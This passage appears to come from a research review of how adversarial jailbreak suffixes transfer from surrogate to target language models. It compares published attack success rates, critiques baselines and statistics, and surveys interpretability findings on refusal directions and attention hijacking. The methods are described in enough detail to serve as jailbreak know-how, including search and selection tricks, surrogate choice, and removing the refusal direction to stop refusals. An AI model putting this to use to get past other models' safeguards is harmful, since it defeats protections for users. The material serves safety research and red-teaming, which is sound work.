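Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, introduce a search method, BOSS, and test it with three existing attacks: GCG, I-GCG and a newer variant, GJO. Their main results use Llama-2-7B-Chat as the surrogate, and an appendix repeats the work with Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Each search used 20 HarmBench requests to find one universal suffix of 20 tokens. The team tested the suffix on HarmBench's standard set of 200 requests and judged the results with HarmBench's classifier. Each search ran for 500 steps with 128 candidates per step, a quarter of GCG's original batch size.

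The table gives success rates (in percent) for the three attacks without BOSS. Direct attacks are in bold.

| Target | GCG from Llama-2 | GCG from Yi | I-GCG from Llama-2 | I-GCG from Yi | GJO from Llama-2 | GJO from Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | **43.7** | 6.5 | **29.8** | 2.5 | **64.3** | 2.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 49.8 | **70.5** | 51.5 | **23.5** | 66.3 | **71.5** |
| Qwen2-7B | 72.2 | 58.0 | 43.0 | 28.5 | 80.2 | 60.5 |
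| Vicuna-7B | 73.8 | 52.0 | 74.8 | 15.0 | 78.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 13.2 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.0 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 35.0 | 68.8 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.8 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 41.7 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3 | 49.5 | 71.8 | 65.5 | 63.2 | 64.5 |

Plain GCG suffixes optimized on Llama-2 succeeded much more often on Mistral-7B (79.0%) and Qwen2-7B (72.2%) than on Llama-2 itself (43.7%), and rarely on Gemma-7B (5.8%). The target affected plain GCG's success rate far more than the surrogate did. With Llama-2 as the surrogate, success rates varied by 73 percentage points across targets, while switching the surrogate to Yi changed the rate on each of the six shared targets by at most 22 points. The switch lowered success on Vicuna and Qwen2, raised it on Mistral and GPT-3.5, and made little difference on Gemma and Gemini.

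Suffixes from the Llama-2 surrogate worked on Yi 49.8% of the time, but suffixes from the Yi surrogate worked on Llama-2 only 6.5% of the time.

This asymmetry distorts the paper's averages, because the Yi average includes Llama-2, the hardest target for Yi's suffixes, while the Llama-2 average includes Yi, a much easier target. With plain GCG, Llama-2 averages 52.5% as a surrogate and Yi 43.1% over their seven targets each, but the averages are 53.2% and 49.3% over the six targets they share. With BOSS, Yi has the higher average, 71.2% against 66.4%.

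I-GCG shows the largest difference between surrogates on the shared targets, 55.1% against 32.3%, but its search on Yi went badly, and the suffix reached only 23.5% on Yi itself. With BOSS, that figure rose to 78.5%, and the two surrogates' averages on the shared targets came within a point of each other. Poor transfer may therefore come from a poor search on the surrogate rather than a lasting property of the model, and a single search isn't enough to tell which.

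The Llama-2 results look like averages over three seeds, as the paper describes, but the Yi results may well come from single searches. According to the caption in the appendix, all the standard deviations there are placeholders. All 48 success rates there are also multiples of half a percentage point, as they would be for one run on 200 requests. If they were averages of three runs, about two thirds would not be multiples of half a point. Differences of a few points between the surrogates are therefore too small to interpret.

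### A wider grid with the same pattern

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG on five open models and tested the resulting strings on all five, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. They wanted to know whether a string works better before or after the request, so their main comparison counts a success if it works in either place, which gives the attacker two tries. The next table gives the success rate (in percent) for one try, with the string placed after the request, where the search had optimized it.

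| Surrogate | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | **11** | 0 | 33 | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | **45** | 34 | 0 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 11 | 1 | **94** | 0 | 19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20 | 4 | 44 | **40** | 24 |
| Vicuna-7B | 10 | 1 | 34 | 0 | **91** |

The second try makes a large difference on Vicuna, where suffixes from Llama-2 worked on 24% of requests in their intended position but on 73% when success in either position counted.

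No suffix from another model worked on Llama-2, but every surrogate produced some that worked on Mistral. Suffixes from DeepSeek worked on only 11% of requests to DeepSeek itself but 33% of requests to Mistral. Llama-2 was the best surrogate for three of its four targets and one point behind the best for the fourth. This somewhat supports the idea that suffixes from a well-defended surrogate transfer better, although Llama-2's lead on DeepSeek was only one request in 100, and Yi matched or beat it on several targets in the BOSS tests.

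The choice of surrogate made little difference on some targets. When Eddoubi and colleagues searched for strings placed before the request, strings from the four other surrogates worked on 48% to 54% of requests on Vicuna. These similar rates suggest that Vicuna often complies when almost any optimized string comes first, or that it would have answered many of these requests without one.

### The missing baseline

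Neither grid includes ΔASR. This matters most for permissive models such as Mistral-7B, where an unknown share of the 79.0% in the BOSS tests may come from requests it would have answered without the attack.

Xiao and colleagues' input template makes a baseline especially necessary. It places the optimized string before the request, despite the name "suffix", and then adds a plain-language instruction to begin the reply with the target response. The paper gives no other template for plain GCG. Such an instruction can have a large effect by itself. In the original GCG paper, it made Pythia-12B about as compliant as a suffix did. The right baseline would therefore keep the instruction and remove only the optimized string.

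The results suggest that Mistral's baseline isn't close to 79%. The I-GCG suffix from Yi worked on only 35.0% of requests to Mistral, so the baseline should be no higher than about 35%, unless the suffix made Mistral less likely to answer. This evidence is weak because suffixes sometimes have that effect, as Wu and colleagues' results on two DeepSeek models showed.

The missing baseline doesn't affect comparisons between surrogates on one target. Subtracting the same baseline from Mistral's 79.0% and 86.5% leaves the difference at 7.5 points, provided both exceed the baseline. Without baselines, comparisons between targets are unreliable, because a model that looks vulnerable to transfer may simply refuse less.

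### Lowest loss, best suffix

Xiao and colleagues' main finding is that the suffix with the lowest loss on the surrogate is often not the most successful one. In a universal search, the average loss can keep falling while the attack still fails on hard requests, because the target responses become even more likely for easy requests that the model already answers.

BOSS divides the usual 500 steps among several searches. It makes ten runs of 30 steps, picks four of the resulting suffixes, continues each for 50 steps and chooses a winner from all 14. To choose, it first discards suffixes that bring too few of the training requests below a loss threshold. It then ranks the rest by

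$$S = 0.45\,\bar{L}_{\text{all}} + 0.20\,\bar{L}_{\text{hard}}$$

where $\bar{L}_{\text{all}}$ is the average loss over all training requests and $\bar{L}_{\text{hard}}$ is the average over the half with the highest losses. Both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within the group of suffixes, and the lowest $S$ wins. The paper's list of settings omits the loss threshold and the tolerance for discarding suffixes, so another team would have to get them from the code or guess.

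The clearest evidence comes from a variant of BOSS that picks the four suffixes to continue in the same way but chooses the final winner by average loss alone. With plain GCG, this variant succeeded on 55.0% of requests on Llama-2, compared with 78.7% for full BOSS. The gap was also large on Yi (51.0% against 82.2%) and GPT-3.5 (54.3% against 80.5%), but small on Vicuna and Gemma.

The better rule also helped on the surrogate, so part of the problem is unrelated to transfer. Low loss is an imperfect sign of success even on the model where the search measured it. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports a similar result for RAILS, a search that uses a model's output probabilities instead of gradients. Choosing the lowest-loss string gave a success rate of 42% on Llama-2. Saving candidates from throughout the search, testing 100 of them on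 the surrogate and keeping one that worked gave 77% to 78%. This selection requires extra model replies and a classifier to judge them, but no access to the target.

Three seeds are too few to estimate one of the BOSS results precisely. When I-GCG used the BOSS rule only to pick the four suffixes to continue, its success rate on Qwen2-7B was 40.8 ± 30.9%. Three runs at 10%, 41% and 72% would give roughly these numbers, and so would 23%, 23% and 76.5%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the mean would cover the whole range from 0 to 100%. The same variant had much smaller reported standard deviations on other targets, 1.8 points on Vicuna and 4.3 on Mistral. If the Qwen2 figure is correct, three suffixes that performed almost equally on Vicuna had very different success rates on Qwen2.

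However, the cell may be wrong. The paper gives this variant's average over seven targets as 57.9 ± 0.6%, but a standard deviation of 30.9 on one target would make that average vary by at least 2.6 points between seeds, even if every other target moved in the opposite direction. The seven printed rates also average 55.6%, not 57.9%. Several other averages for the Llama-2 surrogate differ from their cells by up to 5.4 points, so the averages over shared targets given earlier come from the individual cells.

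### How a suffix fits its surrogate too closely

A suffix can also exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that other models lack. Selection alone can cause this, as the following example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the loss starts at 2.0, and each candidate suffix changes it by an amount common to all models plus an amount specific to each model.

| Candidate | Shared effect | Surrogate only | Loss on surrogate | Target only | Loss on target |
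|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −0.6 | **1.3** | +0.1 | 2.0 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.0 | **1.5** |
| C | −0.2 | +0.1 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| D | +0.3 | −0.1 | 2.2 | +0.1 | 2.4 |
| E | +0.5 | +0.7 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

The average loss is 2.0 on both models. A search that keeps the candidate with the lowest surrogate loss picks A, which has a loss of 1.3 on the surrogate but only an average loss of 2.0 on the target. B had a slightly higher loss than A on the surrogate and would have transferred well to the target.

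With many candidates, the loss of advantage becomes predictable. If the shared and surrogate-only effects are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{own}}$, the expected fraction of the advantage that carries over is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \sigma^2_{\text{own}}}$$

Suppose the shared and surrogate-only parts of the loss each have a standard deviation of 0.2. The best of 100 candidates then has a loss about 0.71 below average on the surrogate and 0.35 below average on the target. For the best of 10,000, the differences are 1.09 and 0.54. In this simple model, a bigger search still helps on the target, but the surrogate's loss overstates the improvement by a growing amount. GCG also builds each step on the last, so in practice the surrogate-only part could come to account for most of the improvement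 on the surrogate.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, trace the part of an attack that works only on the surrogate to the token-forcing loss. They argue that this loss contains two superfluous constraints. The response pattern constraint makes the model start with a fixed sentence, although a jailbroken model might naturally start with a different one that is just as harmful. The token tail constraint scores every token of that sentence, including trivial layout details. For example, when asked to write out steps, Llama-3 and Gemma tend to put "Step 1" in bold after a blank line, while Llama-2 uses a single line break and no bold. Optimizing a suffix to produce one model's layout therefore does not help it work on another model.

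Let $L_t$ be the loss on the reply that the jailbroken model would actually give, and suppose that only the first $s$ of its $k$ tokens are needed to get the model to comply. The original loss $L$ then splits into three parts:

$$L = \underbrace{(L - L_t)}_{\text{response pattern}} + \underbrace{\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{s} \log p_i\right)}_{\text{needed opening}} + \underbrace{\left(-\sum_{i=s+1}^{k} \log p_i\right)}_{\text{token tail}}$$

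Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ of the actual reply, given everything before it. GJO, the paper's method, is meant to leave only the middle part. It reduces the first part by telling the model in the prompt how to begin, so that its natural reply resembles the target response. It removes the last part by computing the loss on only the opening tokens, and two tokens were enough. It also puts the optimized string before the request.

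The team removed the constraints separately on two surrogates, with three runs each, 100-token strings and the same number of HarmBench requests as in the BOSS tests. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Constraints kept | Llama-3-8B, direct | Llama-3-8B, mean of seven targets | Llama-2-7B, direct | Llama-2-7B, mean of seven targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (GCG baseline) | 31.5 ± 27.6 | 18.4 | 50.8 ± 14.7 | 20.5 |
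| Response pattern only | 25.8 ± 19.6 | 14.1 | 20.7 ± 7.6 | 18.6 |
| Token tail only | 51.0 ± 25.3 | 44.8 | 81.7 ± 1.2 | 49.3 |
| Neither (GJO) | 85.2 ± 0.3 | 50.3 | 77.8 ± 1.5 | 49.9 |

Nearly all the improvement in transfer came from removing the response pattern constraint. Removing the token tail as well added 5.5 points for suffixes from Llama-3 and 0.6 points for those from Llama-2. Removing the tail had a larger effect on Llama-2, a difficult target, where suffixes from Llama-3 worked 4.7% of the time with the tail and 21.0% without it.

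The ablation lacks a condition with the instruction and no optimized string, which it needs because the main gain comes from adding the instruction to the prompt. The instruction alone might work on weakly defended targets such as Qwen2 and Vicuna. It's unlikely to explain all the results, because removing the tail of the optimized string changed the result on Llama-2 under the same instruction.

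The improvement was also much smaller on the best-defended targets. With Llama-2 as the surrogate, GJO had a success rate of about 82% on Qwen2 and Vicuna, but only 5.2% on Llama-3 and 16.7% on GPT-4. Success also depended on the set of requests. On GPT-3.5, strings optimized on Llama-3 worked for 72.2% of HarmBench requests but only 10.9% of those in WildAttack, a collection from real jailbreak attempts and online platforms.

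The instruction may also explain why the two papers' results for plain GCG conflict. Both teams searched on Llama-2 with 20 HarmBench requests, tested on 200, and used the same classifier.

| Target | GCG, Yang and colleagues | GCG, Xiao and colleagues | GJO, Yang and colleagues | GJO, Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (direct) | 50.8 | 43.7 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.3 | 72.2 | 81.8 | 80.2 |
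| Vicuna-7B | 18.7 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 32.3 | 49.8 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3 | 43.3 | 80.2 | 63.2 |

For GJO, the two teams' results agree within four points on all four open models to which the strings transferred, which is a good reproduction. For plain GCG, they differ by 47 points on Qwen2 and 55 on Vicuna. Xiao and colleagues' template matches the one Yang and colleagues designed for GJO, including the instruction about how to begin. If Xiao and colleagues used it for every attack, their plain GCG already included the most valuable part of GJO. String length and batch size also differed, and the instruction can't explain why Xiao and colleagues' GCG did worse on GPT-3.5. The two papers seem to run the same baseline on the same models, but their results support opposite conclusions about whether GCG transfers to Vicuna.

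The length of a string could also affect how closely it fits the surrogate. Nurlanov and colleagues found that strings of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama-2, but strings of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Yang and colleagues, however, got better results with 100 tokens than with 50 or 20. The two findings may be compatible, because Yang and colleagues optimized each string over 20 requests, which makes it harder for a string to exploit quirks of a single request.

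### Ways of choosing a surrogate

A common remedy is to search on several surrogates together, so that one model's quirks affect the result less. GCG does this by adding the models' gradients, which makes no sense if entry 5,000 stands for different text in each model. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* therefore describes universal GCG across several models only when they share a tokenizer. The original paper's four surrogates all derived from Llama, so they offered much less variety than four unrelated models would have.

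RAILS avoids the limit because it needs only the loss. It proposes a string, converts it to text, tokenizes that text with each model's own tokenizer and adds up the losses, giving more weight to models on which the attack has not yet succeeded. Nurlanov and colleagues report that adding surrogates with different tokenizers raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%. These rates fit a test set of 41 requests, so successes apparently rose from five to nine. The researchers tried up to 20 strings per request and took their GCG figures from earlier work. Mixed ensembles look promising on this evidence, but the size of their advantage over ordinary GCG ensembles is uncertain.

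Another option is to choose a surrogate whose outputs resemble the target's, as suggested by Zou and colleagues' explanation that GPT-3.5 was vulnerable because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's replies. But transfer between Llama-2 and Yi differed by direction, which similarity can't explain because it is the same both ways. Shared formatting is no better a guide in Yang and colleagues' results. Gemma and Llama-3 have the same preferred layout, yet when the loss included the token tail, strings from Llama-3 worked on Gemma 4.5% of the time, compared with 15.5% for strings from Llama-2. Similarity may help on targets with comparable defences, but it can't replace a measure of how hard the target is to attack. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that success depends on the model, the vulnerability of the request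 and the potency of the suffix, which researchers have also tried to predict from models' internal activity.

Surrogate choice is easier to assess when the attacker can't tune the attack on the final target. *Global Challenge for Safe and Secure LLMs Track 1* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that scored attacks partly on undisclosed models. In the first round, the winning team succeeded on 96% of 50 behaviours on Llama-2 and 98% on both Vicuna and a secret model. The team wrapped its suffixes in a hand-written scenario, so the results don't show how well the suffixes work alone. At each search step, the team tested the five suffixes with the lowest losses and continued with the most effective one, rather than automatically choosing the one with the lowest loss.

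An attacker who has the target's weights can also use a surrogate to find a starting point for the search. *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a method of this kind called DeGCG. It first searches on one model for a suffix that produces only the first token of the target response, such as "Sure". It then continues the search from that suffix on a second model, using the full target response. The two stages together take 500 steps, the same as the baseline. The second stage needs the target's gradients, so this is not transfer in the usual sense.

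On 159 test requests, ordinary GCG on Llama-2 succeeded 19.5% of the time. Starting with a first-token suffix from Starling, Mistral or OpenChat raised this to 29.6%, 28.9% and 25.2% respectively, and one from Llama-2 itself worked best, at 39.0%. The benefit was less consistent on other target models. On Mistral, ordinary GCG already reached 84.4%, and starting points from other models gave 78.6% to 86.8%. Liu and colleagues do not report how much these results vary across seeds.

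Their ablation, which bears directly on overfitting, replaced the first-token search in the first stage with an ordinary GCG search on the full target response. Starting points from Starling then gave 12.6% on Llama-2, worse than the 19.5% from searching on Llama-2 throughout. Those from Mistral and OpenChat gave 23.9% and 23.3%, also below the first-token versions, though the OpenChat difference was only two points. Suffixes optimized only for the first token on the surrogate were better starting points for another model, which fits Yang and colleagues' case against scoring the whole target response.

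### A model that doesn't write from left to right

Changing the architecture is a harder test of transfer. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* targets LLaDA, which starts with a masked reply and fills in many positions over several rounds, using context on both sides. The experiment used 50 AdvBench requests that the base version of LLaDA had refused. It compared suffixes optimized on LLaDA from scratch, suffixes whose search began on Qwen 2.5, a conventional model, and direct edits to the request's wording.

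Both kinds of suffix largely failed, even with Qwen as the surrogate model. Editing the request worked better, but some edits replaced important words, and answering an altered request doesn't necessarily mean the model has been jailbroken on the original.

Loss predicted attack success especially poorly on LLaDA. In one set of ten edited requests, the only successful one had the third-highest loss (31.26), while the model refused the one with the lowest (24.63). The loss was also noisy because LLaDA does not give a simple left-to-right probability for a reply. The software has to estimate that probability by masking random parts of the text, and 128 model calls are recommended for a stable estimate.

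The failure is weak evidence that diffusion models resist suffix attacks. The search from scratch tried only 1,920 candidates, less than 1% of the number in the original GCG recipe. A fair comparison would run the same search on a conventional model. Without that comparison, the small number of candidates, the noisy loss and the change of architecture are all possible reasons for the failure.

### When the surrogate only gives hints

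The choice of surrogate matters much less when the attack can also use the target's replies. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) test one such attack, TriageFuzz, in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*. It uses a surrogate's internal signals to find the words most likely to trigger a refusal and to rank rewritten prompts. Another language model rewrites the prompts, and the attack queries the target until a prompt works or the budget runs out.

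The team ran the attack with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B as surrogates against six open targets. With 25 queries per request, changing the surrogate moved the success rate on each target by two to four points, and the averages over all six were 92.2%, 90.9% and 90.5%. A bad hint from the surrogate makes this attack use a few more queries, whereas a GCG suffix that fits its surrogate too closely fails on the target. Success rates above 85% also limit how much the results can differ between surrogates.

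With only ten queries, the attack got less feedback from the target, and results had more room to differ between surrogates. They still differed by only two percentage points on Gemma-2-9B, but by ten on Llama-3-8B. There, Mistral gave the best result (52.5%) and Llama-3.1, the surrogate from the target's own family, gave the worst (42.5%).

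## What measurements inside models say about when a suffix transfers

The surrogate experiments measured how often suffixes transfer but did little to explain why, or why they transferred so much more easily from Llama-2 to Yi than from Yi to Llama-2. Some researchers have looked for explanations in the models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Much of this work builds on the finding that a single direction in activation space strongly influences whether a chat model refuses.

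### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found the direction by comparing averages. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the template tokens between the request and the reply. The difference between the two averages is a candidate direction:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmful}} \mathbf{x}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{harmless}} \mathbf{x}(t)$$

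Here $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the activation for request $t$ at one layer and one token position. Each combination of layer and position gives one candidate. The team kept the one that best controlled refusal on 64 further requests while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

They then altered the activations of running models. To induce refusal, they added $\mathbf{r}$. To prevent it, they removed each activation's component along the direction, where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1:

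$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

If activations had only two numbers and the refusal direction lay along the first, this would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4).

In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refuse. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction affects refusal and isn't merely correlated with it.

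Removing the direction doesn't always remove refusal, though. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests when it had no system message but only 22.6% with its default one. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with and without preference training, so its existence can't explain why preference-trained models held up better in Meade and colleagues' tests.

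Later work suggests that activity along a single direction is a useful but incomplete summary of whether a model is about to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and finds them distinct, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing too much and too little. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separates refusal from harmfulness, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

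### How far a suffix pushes

Arditi and colleagues also studied one adversarial suffix on one model, Qwen-1.8B-Chat. On 128 harmful requests, the refusal direction was strongly active at the last token before the reply, and it stayed active when they appended a random suffix of the same length. The adversarial suffix reduced its activity to about the level seen on harmless requests.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied the same effect on a much larger scale in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, which they released in October 2025 and revised in 2026. The revised version covers four models (Qwen, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3.2) and 100 requests, with 100 suffixes per request on each model. Trying each suffix on the other 99 requests gives 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

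For each combination, they took three measurements. Write $\mathbf{h}(p)$ for the activation at the end of request $p$, and $\mathbf{h}(p{+}s)$ for the activation once suffix $s$ follows it. Apart from scaling, the measurements are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{refusal connectivity} &= \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}(p)\\
\text{suffix push} &= \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}(p) - \hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}(p{+}s)\\
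\text{orthogonal shift} &= \left\lVert (I - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top})\,(\mathbf{h}(p{+}s) - \mathbf{h}(p)) \right\rVert
\end{aligned}$$

Refusal connectivity is how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without the suffix. Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces that activation, and orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the model's activations perpendicular to the refusal direction.

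Ball and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression for each model to see how well these measurements explain which combinations succeed. The regression allows for some requests being easier and some suffixes stronger than others. The table gives the change in the log-odds of success per standard deviation of each measurement, and the share of variation that the measurements explain together. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

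| Suffix made on → tested on | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Qwen | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna → Vicuna | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 → Llama 2 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 → Llama 3.2 | −0.18 (n.s.) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 → Qwen | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Qwen → Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (n.s.) | −0.99 (n.s.) | 1.59 (n.s.) | 4% |

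For Qwen, one extra standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 1% chance to about 18%. For Llama 3.2, it multiplies the odds by 2.9 and would raise a 1% chance to about 3%.

Push is the most dependable of the three measurements. Refusal connectivity matters most on Vicuna, but when Ball and colleagues tested it without the other two measurements, it had no significant effect on the other three models. Orthogonal shift helps transfer on two models and hurts it on two, but it helped on all four in an earlier version of the analysis, which used a simpler regression and only one suffix per request for Vicuna and Llama 2. The effect of push had the same sign in both versions.

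A suffix optimized for one request was only slightly more likely to transfer to a request with a similar meaning than to a less similar one.

The first four rows cover new requests on the model where the search ran, so they measure universality. Only the last two rows measure transfer between models, with 9,900 combinations each. The pattern for transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen resembles the pattern within Qwen. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, too few suffixes worked for the regression to show a pattern. The percentages in the last column measure how well each regression fits the data it was built on, which is an easier test than predicting results on a new model.

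Ball and colleagues ran two experiments to test for more than correlation. In the first, they had Vicuna reword each request ten ways and found that rewordings that activated refusal more were harder to jailbreak. The correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, which account for about 1% and 3% of the variation.

The second experiment changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with more push. With 20 requests and 2,000 suffixes per setting, the success rate rose from 1.38% to 2.14% at the best of six weights and fell below 1.38% at two others. Favouring orthogonal shift raised the rate from 1.45% to 2.65% at the smallest weight but cut it to 0.1% at the largest. More than 97% of combinations failed even at the best settings. The experiment is better evidence of cause than the regression, but picking the best of six weights after seeing the results exaggerates the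 gain.

### Suffixes that dominate attention

Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones in a model, so a suffix can influence the reply only through attention. Arditi and colleagues studied one suffix and looked at the eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction. These components normally drew on the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was added, they drew mostly on the suffix.

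Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) followed this up in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* with 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B. Each suffix was optimized on one request and tested on 741. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers first took 1,000 successful attacks and stopped the template tokens just before the reply from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks then failed, whereas cutting the suffix off from other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally. Most attacks still failed when the same attention was blocked but the researchers wrote the affirmative opening into the reply themselves, so the suffix does more than produce "Sure". They also took 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request and copied the attention output at those template tokens from the successful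 attack into the failed one, which usually made it succeed.

To measure how much a suffix dominates, they split the attention output at the last template token, $\mathbf{y}$, into contributions from each earlier token. If $\mathbf{y}_{\text{suffix}}$ is the part that comes from the suffix, its dominance is

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\mathbf{y}_{\text{suffix}} \cdot \mathbf{y}}{\lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert^2}$$

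The scores of all tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks. Across 350 suffixes, average dominance at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with universality (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The team chose that layer using ten requests and got similar values on 20 others. The relationship also held among attacks that the model refused, so attack success alone doesn't explain it.

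Two interventions support the account. Adding an attention term to GCG's loss made single-request suffixes work on more requests. The average share rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma-2-2B, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text cut the success rate of a set of GCG attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24% on the same three models, and lowered scores on two tests of ordinary ability by at most about two points.

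The mechanism therefore extends beyond the model where Ben-Tov and colleagues found it, but they tested each suffix on the model that produced it. Their results help explain why some suffixes are universal. They do not show whether a suffix that dominates attention in a surrogate will also dominate it in a different target.

### Do similar models share weaknesses?

An early clue came from models that accept images. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that images transferred well only when they were optimized against several models "highly similar" to the target, but it does not define similarity mathematically.

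Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured the similarity between models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In each model, they listed every prompt's neighbours, the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both divided by the number found in at least one. A similarity of 0.42 means that, on average, about 59 of a prompt's 100 neighbours are the same in both models.

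They then ran a fixed set of 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model and measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The predictions were good for every highly similar pair and varied widely in quality for dissimilar pairs. This result is a correlation, and it concerns only how prompts rank, so a resistant target that answered only 1% of the prompts could still get a high score if they were the strongest 1% on the surrogate. They also averaged the scores for the two directions of transfer in each pair, which hides asymmetries like the one between Llama-2 and Yi, and they measured similarity at a fixed layer depth, chosen because it predicted transfer best.

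Their second experiment is more informative because it changes similarity deliberately. They trained each of three surrogates on its target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with the surrogate's own refusals so that it kept its safety behaviour. The largest change was for Qwen-2.5-14B, whose similarity to Gemma-2-27B rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After training, jailbreaks that were strong on the surrogates worked better on the targets, and so did new GCG suffixes optimized on the surrogates. This fits Zou and colleagues' explanation for transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5.

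Comparing the surrogate before and after training doesn't prove that similarity was the reason, because training on another model's replies also changes style, formatting and perhaps how easily attacks succeed on the surrogate. Transfer also didn't rise consistently with similarity during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer.

For GCG suffixes, the evidence is mixed. *AnchorRep* compares similarity between models with GCG transfer across 13 models in three families, after excluding outliers. On its main measure, the rank correlation was +0.91 within families but −0.34 between them. The sign also flipped on three other measures. An attacker whose only surrogates come from other families would do slightly worse by picking the one most similar to the target.

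The defence in *AnchorRep* trains a model to represent harmful requests differently from another model, and transfer to Mistral-7B falls from 36% to about 1%. The experiment gives no reason to think that lower similarity stopped the transfer, because the defence also trains the model directly to refuse. In a version without the similarity term, transfer fell to zero even though similarity on harmful requests was about twice as high. That version refused far more borderline requests, so the similarity term may make the defence more usable.

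Different models seem to share some structure. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an auxiliary network to break activations into features and finds that suffixes activate overlapping sets of them, with more overlap within families than between them. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) maps the refusal direction from Mamba into Mistral, which has a different architecture, and removes it there. Attack success was 60.0%, compared with 27.0% for a random direction.

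But a researcher has to build that mapping, and a suffix doesn't come with one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to an input image often fooled other image classifiers, while changes made directly to one classifier's internal activations almost never did. Two models can encode the same thing in different coordinates, so a shared concept of refusal isn't enough to predict that the same suffix will suppress refusal in both.

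### What this explains about failed replications

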